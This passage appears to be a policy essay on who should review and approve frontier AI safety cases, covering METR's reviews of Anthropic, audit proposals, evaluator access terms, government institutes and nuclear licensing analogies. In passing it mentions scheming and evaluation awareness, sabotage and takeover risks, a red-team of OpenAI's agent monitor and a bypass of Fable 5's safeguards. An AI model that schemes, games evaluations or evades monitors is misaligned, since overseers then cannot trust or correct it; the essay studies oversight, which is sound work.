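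CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. DeepMind could also narrow its claim to sabotage and takeover, the subjects of its short discussion of human employees, since both counter-examples were accidents. But the case would then not cover harm from mistakes, and the reviewers had already complained that they could not tell whether it did.

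The reviewers also checked DeepMind's premises against the sources cited for them. DeepMind gave "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that humans under oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper drawing an analogy with human staff, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. DeepMind cited expert consensus for the claim that a scheming AI would need at least basic awareness of its situation. The reviewers judged that the sources showed at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

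Anyone with time and the right training could have found these faults, which is a reason to publish safety cases. But the six could not have discovered an error like the one about training pressure at Anthropic, because that required someone at the company to go back to the records.

### When a review faults the argument and the decision stands

One fair objection is that none of this affected whether anyone used the models. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed with its conclusion, and the company carried on. METR has been more critical of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed an early-warning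 threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low.

Defenders of this view want developers to decide after outside review, but so far the review has usually followed the decision. Anthropic had already deployed Opus 4 when METR's official review began in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished in March 2026. The review of the DeepMind case came out the year after the case itself. These reviews could hardly have changed the decisions to release the models. The defenders' best reply is that a report can also cover later models. Anthropic's 2025 report applied to future models within a stated scope, so the criticism arrived in time for those.

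A decision that stays the same after review can still be right, since someone can argue badly for a true claim. It is more useful to ask why the reviewer agrees with the conclusion despite the faults. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, because it came from the release.

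Suppose the evaluator says that Model M's tests are too weak, but supports the release anyway because similar models have been available for a year without trouble. The developer should add this reason to its safety case. Others could then challenge it, for example by pointing out that criminals may need more than a year to learn to use such models, and the developer would have to respond. If the reason appears only in the evaluator's letter, the developer releases Model M based on an argument that no one has reviewed.

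Reviewers can also apply different standards. METR asked whether it believed the conclusion, given what it also knew from other sources. The DeepMind reviewers asked how well the written argument supported the claim. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the DeepMind reviewers' question is the right one for deciding on release. Opus 4.6 might well have failed by that standard, since METR found that the evidence for one of Anthropic's four general claims did not convincingly add up to strong support. A developer that asks only for METR's kind of verdict can get an endorsement while its safety case still has gaps.

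### What changed after the criticism

Defenders of the view reply that published criticism improves the next report, and they are partly right. METR's reviews document several changes:

- **Fewer issues in 2025.** An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version contained three and nine, some of them new.
- **More detail for the public.** METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information about differences between its models. The final report included some of it.
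- **A revised argument in 2026.** METR shared its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report six days later. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of the significant issues, METR had objected that Anthropic traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could also cause it.

METR (2026) announced both versions of its Opus 4.6 review together and recommended the earlier one because it covers the report as METR first received it. Readers can therefore compare the two and see how the criticism improved the argument.

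Most of these changes are to what Anthropic wrote, and a better explanation does not make a model safer. METR did find it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps to avoid unnecessary training pressure on the reasoning of future models. In 2026 METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of its coding tool, Claude Code, up from 10%. Outside review is better judged by whether a company acts on such advice than by how many issues are resolved.

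Some objections also persist from one report to the next. METR raised evaluation awareness as a significant issue in October 2025 and again in March 2026, after Anthropic had revised its report. In August 2026, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. METR's repeated objection may have contributed to this, but the models had also become more capable by then.

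Reports can also get worse. In 2025 Anthropic stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. The Opus 4.6 report left out this condition. METR rated the omission a significant issue and asked Anthropic to restore the condition, but the request was still outstanding after the revision.

Outsiders learn a good deal from these reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He adds the condition that the company is not silently leaving out the worst. A reviewer with inside access can partly test that condition, but only if the company lets them look in the right places.

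Even a thorough reviewer with full access would not settle whether people outside the company should have to bear a risk that is "very low but not negligible". METR's three scales cover only the information, the reasoning and the truth of the claim. The civil group's objection to Model M is about who should have to bear the risk. The developer could invite the group to review the case as well, but the developer would still decide how much risk the hospitals should bear for the sake of its product.

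## The view that independent evaluators should certify or publish a verdict

When a developer invites a review, it controls who looks, what they see and often what they may publish. Some researchers instead want independent bodies to examine developers routinely and publish a verdict that customers, insurers and governments can rely on. Some also want developers to hold back a release if the verdict is bad.

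### The case for auditing developers

Miles Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. If a company published everything about a model, they argue, outsiders could judge it for themselves, but some of the details would help attackers or competitors, and most readers could not interpret them. Letting companies check their own work has a poor record in other industries. An auditor avoids both problems by reading the private material and publishing a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books.

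The auditor would verify the company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also cover the whole company, because a model that the public never uses can still do harm from inside the company, and thieves can steal a model that passed every test.

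Readers also need to know how thorough the audit was, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they consider current best practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so every audit possible today depends to some degree on the company's honesty.

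They also want each verdict to list its assumptions and to expire when any assumption fails. For example, an auditor's approval of Model M would lapse if the developer later gave users new hacking tools. Several members of the group work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR, so they have experience of the work but also an interest in more audits being done.

### Checking a company against its own rules

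In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its published safety framework. A separate adequacy review would assess whether the framework is good enough.

Supporters of this view expect companies to keep their promises better if someone will check. In studies from other fields, employees worked better when they expected an audit, and some may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. For AI companies, this evidence is suggestive at best. Reviewers can also be a security risk. One study counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to get into Capital One's banking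 data.

Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of the review, and the company chooses among them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm such as METR | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | How the company says it governs itself | Also its internal procedures, and interviews with staff | Also its daily operations and technical systems |
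| Method | The framework as written | A short list of specific checks | A full list of specific checks |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

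Even under the comprehensive version, a company could release a model while breaking parts of its own framework. Homewood and colleagues list a stricter option, which would block some actions until the company complies in every area, but leave it out of all three packages. A yearly review would also miss many releases. METR published its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and had evaluated Opus 5.5 by September, according to METR's *Updates*.

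Model M could easily pass a compliance review, because its score of 31 is below the developer's threshold of 50. The reviewer would confirm that the developer ran the tests and counted correctly. The civil group's objection to the threshold would fall outside the review, and so would the evaluator's complaint, unless the framework requires the model to have an attacker's tools during testing. An adequacy review could cover both.

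### The narrower role that developers describe

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says outside assessors can confirm the developer's results, test the model with methods of their own, or supply skills the developer lacks. For Model M, the assessor might rerun the 100 tasks to check the score of 31, or attack a test network with the tools a criminal would use. It might also help the developer design tests on hospital equipment, if nobody at the company knows how such equipment works.

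An assessor who helped design a test is poorly placed to judge it afterwards, just as an accountant should not audit books she kept. The Forum treats all three as services to the developer, which can combine them as it sees fit and decide when to call in assessors and how deeply they look. The Forum says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal processes, and its arrangement does not require a public verdict.

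The Forum gives practical reasons for caution. Few organisations can do this work well, and without technical standards it is hard to compare two assessors' results. An outsider who reviews a whole safety argument mostly reads documents, which describe how the company designed its safeguards but not necessarily how they work in practice. The review also covers only one point in time. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in stressing these problems, but the problems apply equally to the audits that Brundage and colleagues want.

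### Access and publication terms in 2026

Evaluators used to work under much looser arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that it had piloted informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press headline that month was *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Such a general pledge does not settle what evaluators may see or publish, so each company still has to negotiate terms with each evaluator.

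Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator may need the information that a company most wants to protect. For instance, a description of how a model was trained can help an evaluator judge the risk, but it can also help a competitor copy the method.

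On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators receive | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information and they can dispute the redactions in public |
| 3 | Access similar to an employee's | Similar rights to tier 2 |

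The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

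Accounts of the limits differ. CNA reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News lists the same three as things Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. If METR cannot see the architecture, it may miss a risk that it could have taken into account even without being allowed to describe the architecture.

METR had published its own conditions the day before, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms partly meet these conditions. The company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can object publicly to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR said its report will describe the limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access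 In AI Safety Push*.

OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access, but the work METR has listed at OpenAI consists of separate projects. In one, whose results METR published in October, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people can learn a lot about one system in three weeks, but they cannot follow the company's decisions over months, as an embedded evaluator could.

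### What METR could publish in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of an assessment done under a broad redaction right, which let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". METR published it on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the tiers, but its redaction terms were wider than those of October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work had begun well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. The assessment is therefore only indirect evidence about the October terms.

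METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

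The terms did let METR tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR therefore acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

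One gap concerns what might slow progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes the assessment to mean that no observed bottleneck would stop the acceleration, but complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader who expects a shortage of computing power to slow Anthropic down cannot find out whether METR considered that properly.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The second reason is good if METR is right about the acceleration. But both reasons favor redaction, so outsiders cannot tell which one led to a particular redaction. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: the public gets a redacted report, while the company's board,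 and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one. A regulator could then check whether a redaction had removed something the public needed to know.

Even with these redactions, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR was able to make a criticism that someone with only the public report could not have made. Using figures in the private report, it calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers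 more.

Earlier, Anthropic had redacted parts of its own text. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted versions of the company's first sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. In its review of March 2026, METR (2026) assessed such decisions against four criteria, including their scope. In November Anthropic redacted the evaluator's report instead, so it decided how much of the case for an outside verdict the public could read.

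Suppose Model M's developer lets the evaluator publish the sentence "the second round of tests satisfied us" but removes the score and the method. A sceptical hospital manager can't object that the tests were too easy, because she doesn't know what they were. She can only question whether the evaluator is competent and independent. The more the developer redacts, the more her judgement depends on her trust in the evaluator.

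### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

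Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation of Anthropic's models, which includes testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Accenture also has a great deal of other business with Anthropic. The two companies have a multiyear partnership to deploy AI at other firms, with 30,000 people to be trained on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Accenture also sells a security product that runs on Claude, and it projected that its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double in the coming year. A harsh report on Claude's safety could hurt Accenture's sales.

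Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that Accenture will also work with other developers, and Anthropic with other evaluators. Working with other developers might make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still depend on the companies it evaluates.

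METR is in a better position. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

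Defenders of auditing often point out that investors find financial audits useful even though companies pay their own auditors. Much of that usefulness comes from rules and oversight outside the contract between company and auditor. Accountants work to common standards, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and make people wait before moving between jobs at a developer and an auditor. Standard terms would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues still consider payment by the audited company a concern, and they call for urgent work on alternatives.

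The usual reply is that nobody else has the expertise, because people who understand frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that build them, or know people who do. A waiting period would exclude some of the best candidates. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security executive Jacob Krell objected that large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas METR has six people, who will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

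The shortage of experts is a good reason to train more of them and to accept evaluators with some ties to the industry, but not a reason to let developers choose their evaluators. A fund that all developers paid into could hire the same specialists and assign them to companies, so that no developer could pick a friendly one. Changing who pays would not be enough, however. METR paid for its own work with Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided whether to invite METR and what to redact. A company that disliked a verdict could choose not to invite the evaluator again.

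### Opinions and certificates

A published opinion informs other people's decisions, whereas a certificate here means permission that the developer must have before releasing the model. METR's November reports are opinions. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, METR cannot make it act.

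An opinion can still have force if others insist on one. Brundage and colleagues want insurers to state whether they cover AI risks, and governments to require audits before buying AI systems for fields such as health and defence. A developer with a bad audit could still release its model, but it might lose contracts. This would do more for buyers than for people who never chose the product. The patients in the civil group don't buy Model M, so they cannot respond to a bad audit by choosing another model.

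A certifying body would have more power, but it would need a standard to certify against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready. She argues that companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A yes-or-no certificate would also hide uncertainty that a report can include. For example, METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

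For Model M, the certifier would also need a pass mark. If it used the developer's threshold of 50, it would be applying a limit that the developer chose alone. If it chose a lower threshold, a few specialists would be deciding how much risk hospital patients should bear, and the patients would have no more say than before. An evaluator that only publishes an opinion can report that Model M solved 38 tasks with an attacker's tools, explain what a criminal could do with that ability, and leave someone else to decide whether 38 is too many.

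## The view that a public authority should decide

Supporters of a public decider argue that most of the risk falls on people outside the company, so a body that answers to those people should decide whether to accept the safety case. The patients who object to the release of Model M can vote out a government, but not the developer's board or the staff of a certifying body.

A release decision combines a question of fact, how likely the model is to cause harm, with a question of value, how much of that harm other people should have to bear. A hacking expert can estimate the likelihood better than a minister, but her training gives her no special claim to decide how much harm hospital patients should have to bear. A public authority can hire the expert for the facts and leave the question of value to people who must defend their answer in parliament, at elections and in court.

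A law could also give the authority powers that no private reviewer has, such as the power to demand evidence without being invited and to hold every developer to the same limit. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost part of its lead by holding back its Mythos models. If every developer had to meet the same conditions, caution would put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, endorsed the principle on 30 November 2026, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

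Elections do not protect everyone, though. Patients in Kenya have no vote in the country that approves Model M, and patients at home may be a small minority whom the majority is willing to put at risk. The authority therefore also needs a procedure that lets the people at risk present their arguments.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 and runs it as a research organisation within its science department. The institute tests the most capable models before release, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. It also publishes research on what models can do. In one study, it found that two recent models anyone can download were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

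Companies take part voluntarily. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind but no legal power to make any company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. The institute cannot stop a release if it can lose access to models this way.

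The institute reviews for developers and advises the British government. On 29 November its directors sent Burnham a briefing on the growing risks, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. He asked the companies to be transparent but did not require it. He also gave the institute the task of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

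In 2024, the institute's researchers also co-wrote a safety case template for inability arguments about hacking, the kind of argument that Model M's developer uses. Anyone following the template starts with the ways an attacker might use the model, picks test tasks to represent them, and draws a conclusion from the results.

In 2025 its researchers sketched a safety case for a harder problem, an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The sketch relies on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the winner. The developer would have to show that the system has learned to debate well, that debating well implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors.

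This work explains how to build a safety case but does not make the institute the judge of one. The institute has described itself as a secondary check on developers, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for private assurance firms, which the UK Accreditation Service could then certify. Under that plan, still no public body would rule on a particular safety case.

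### The US centre and the Fable 5 case

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and it used to publish its assessments.

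In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of particular models and to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre went on testing models for the government, but the public no longer learns how it rates them. It still issues some general material, such as guidance on AI agents that escape their controls, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. It also worked with Scale AI on a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

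Security agencies have gained a larger role. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified benchmark for hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets them. The director's decision is final, but it leads only to a request for access. Neither the NSA nor CAISSI has enforcement powers like those of the European Commission under the EU's AI Act.

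The Commerce Department used export law to force a frontier model off the market in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

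The company then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong" (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In this case CAISI was a reviewer and Lutnick was the adjudicator. The law he used concerns foreign access, so he did not have to decide whether Fable 5 was safe enough for Americans. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disputed his grounds, saying that several other models could find the same software flaws and that nobody could release a frontier model if every narrow way around its safeguards led to a withdrawal. Anthropic's officials took their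 case to the White House, which was hardly neutral in the dispute.

### How Britain licenses nuclear sites

Nobody may run a nuclear power station in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent public body. The company writes the safety case and remains responsible for it. ONR's inspectors check a sample of it against ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles, concentrating on the parts that matter most for safety. Under the licence, ONR can require the company to get its consent before going past specified points, and can order a shutdown.

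British law requires the company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even if the risk is already below a limit. This means it must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the numerical targets in ONR's principles, the chance that accidents at a site will kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. If the risk is between the two figures, the company has to show why it cannot reasonably reduce it further.

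Under such a rule, Model M's developer would have to do more than point out that 31 is less than 50. It would have to explain why it did not, for example, check the identity of users who ask for help with hacking. If the check is cheap and would stop some attacks, the developer would have to add it whatever the model scored.

The public had some influence on the regulator's view of tolerable risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the long inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to tolerate. The regulator published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992. The civil group in the Model M dispute wants a similar chance to argue about the threshold of 50.

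ONR and its predecessor have also made companies change their designs. In 2009 inspectors objected that the control and safety systems of a new reactor, the EPR, depended too heavily on one another, so that one fault might affect both. EDF and Areva, the companies behind the design, added a backup that does not rely on computers. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports, by contrast, mostly led the company to change their wording.

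Residents have less say over an individual safety case. ONR does not hold hearings where they can contest one, but they can comment on a new design while ONR assesses it, object during the planning process, or ask a court to review the decision.

### How residents contest a nuclear licence in the United States

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act entitles anyone whose interests a licensing decision may affect to request a hearing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the NRC's rule 10 CFR 2.309, a petitioner must have standing (a recognised right to raise a challenge that the other side has to answer) and offer at least one admissible contention (a specific objection that meets the rule's requirements).

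To have standing, a petitioner generally has to show that the licence could harm them and that a ruling in their favour would help. For a new reactor, the NRC usually presumes this for people who live within 50 miles. A group can rely on the standing of one of its members.

A board of three judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, then decides which contentions to admit. If an AI authority adopted the same requirements, the two objections to Model M might fare like this:

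| What the petitioner must do | Evaluator: the tests left out an attacker's tools | Civil group: the threshold of 50 is too high |
|---|---|---|
| State a specific issue and explain its basis | Names the missing tools | Names the threshold and the danger to hospitals |
| Show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding | It is, because the case relies on the tests | It is, if the threshold is open to dispute |
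| Show that the issue matters to the finding the authority must make | With tools, the model might solve 50 tasks | It matters if the authority must find the model "safe enough", but not if it must only find a score below 50 |
| Offer supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | Its own trial with the tools | A hospital security expert's estimate of the harm |
| Point to the part of the application in dispute | The description of the test conditions | The passage that sets the threshold |

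In an American nuclear hearing, the board would decide whether the civil group's objection, *g*, belongs on Dung's list of arguments, using published tests and giving its reasons in writing. A separate NRC rule prevents petitioners from attacking the Commission's regulations in a licensing hearing unless they obtain a waiver. Under such a rule, the civil group could contest the threshold of 50 if Model M's developer had chosen it, but if the authority had written it into a regulation, the group would have had to object when the authority was making the regulation.

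The evaluator has the stronger technical objection, but it might lack standing because Model M may not threaten it or any of its members. An American board can still admit such a party at its discretion, but only if someone else has already qualified for a hearing. The patients and the evaluator would do better if they objected together.

Once the board admits a contention, the applicant bears the burden of proof. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. New evidence must meet a stricter test after the record closes.

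A local group's challenge led to stricter conditions on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. A chemical reaction was cracking the plant's concrete, and the owner, NextEra, relied on laboratory tests of other concrete to argue that it could manage the problem. C-10, a citizens' group, contended that the test specimens did not represent the concrete at Seabrook. The board admitted the contention in 2017 and heard evidence in 2019, after NRC staff had already approved NextEra's plan. In 2020 the board upheld the plan but added binding conditions that required closer monitoring.

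The rules are demanding because petitioners have to support a contention before they can obtain the applicant's internal documents. They must therefore find the weakness in public material, much as the six reviewers of the DeepMind case did. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and streamline its hearings by November 2026, which may change the details of these rules.

### What would carry over to AI

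The British division of labour between company and regulator would carry over easily. Developers would write and own their safety cases, and an authority could examine the most important parts and withhold consent until it was satisfied. The authority could also copy Britain's approach to plant changes, where the company sorts modifications by their importance to safety and needs the regulator's agreement for the most serious ones. Model M's developer could then fix a minor fault on its own but would need the authority's agreement before giving the model new hacking tools.

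Control would also begin early, as it does in nuclear regulation. A nuclear company needs a licence before it builds a reactor, not just before it sells electricity. Developers use powerful models internally before releasing them, so an authority that first looks at a model just before release would miss some of the risk.

Nuclear regulation's numerical risk limits would not transfer so well to AI. Nuclear engineers can use physics and decades of records to estimate how often a pump will fail. Nobody has comparable records for a new AI model, so a claim that it has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster would be mostly guesswork. The authority would have to rely more on tests, safeguards and the duty to take reasonable precautions.

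Geography would matter much less, because criminals could use Model M to attack a hospital anywhere. A 50-mile radius therefore makes no sense as a test of standing. If everyone with a computer could claim to be at risk, the authority might face thousands of petitions. To manage them, it could recognise groups that represent people exposed in a particular way, such as hospital patients, and hear similar contentions together.

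Unlike a reactor, which an authority can shut down, some models also cannot be recalled. Lutnick's order worked because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. A decision after release comes too late for those models, which strengthens the case for requiring consent beforehand.

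### Capacity, capture, speed and political direction

The US government does not have the capacity to do this. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent director, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Britain has found it easier to build a strong team, and in October it announced another £120 million for its institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Parliament or Congress could also charge developers for the work. Both countries' nuclear regulators recover most of their costs from the companies they oversee. Unlike a developer that pays its own auditor, these companies cannot choose or dismiss the regulator.

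Supporters of private evaluators might add that a public authority can grow too close to the industry. The British institute depends on developers' goodwill for access, so it has a reason not to offend them. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. An authority can also be captured if its job includes promoting the industry. Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs partly because critics doubted that one agency could do both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help British assurance firms grow, which is a reasonable aim for a research body but would be awkward if the institute became a regulator.

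A public decision also takes time. While advising the White House, David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Delay is harmful because hospitals could use Model M to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do. A hearing as long as Seabrook's would outlast the model it concerned. But the authority could set itself a deadline of a few weeks, restrict the model to defenders in the meantime, and leave slower disputes until after release, when it could still add conditions. The Fable 5 suspension lasted less than three weeks, which suggests that officials can act quickly when a case is narrow.

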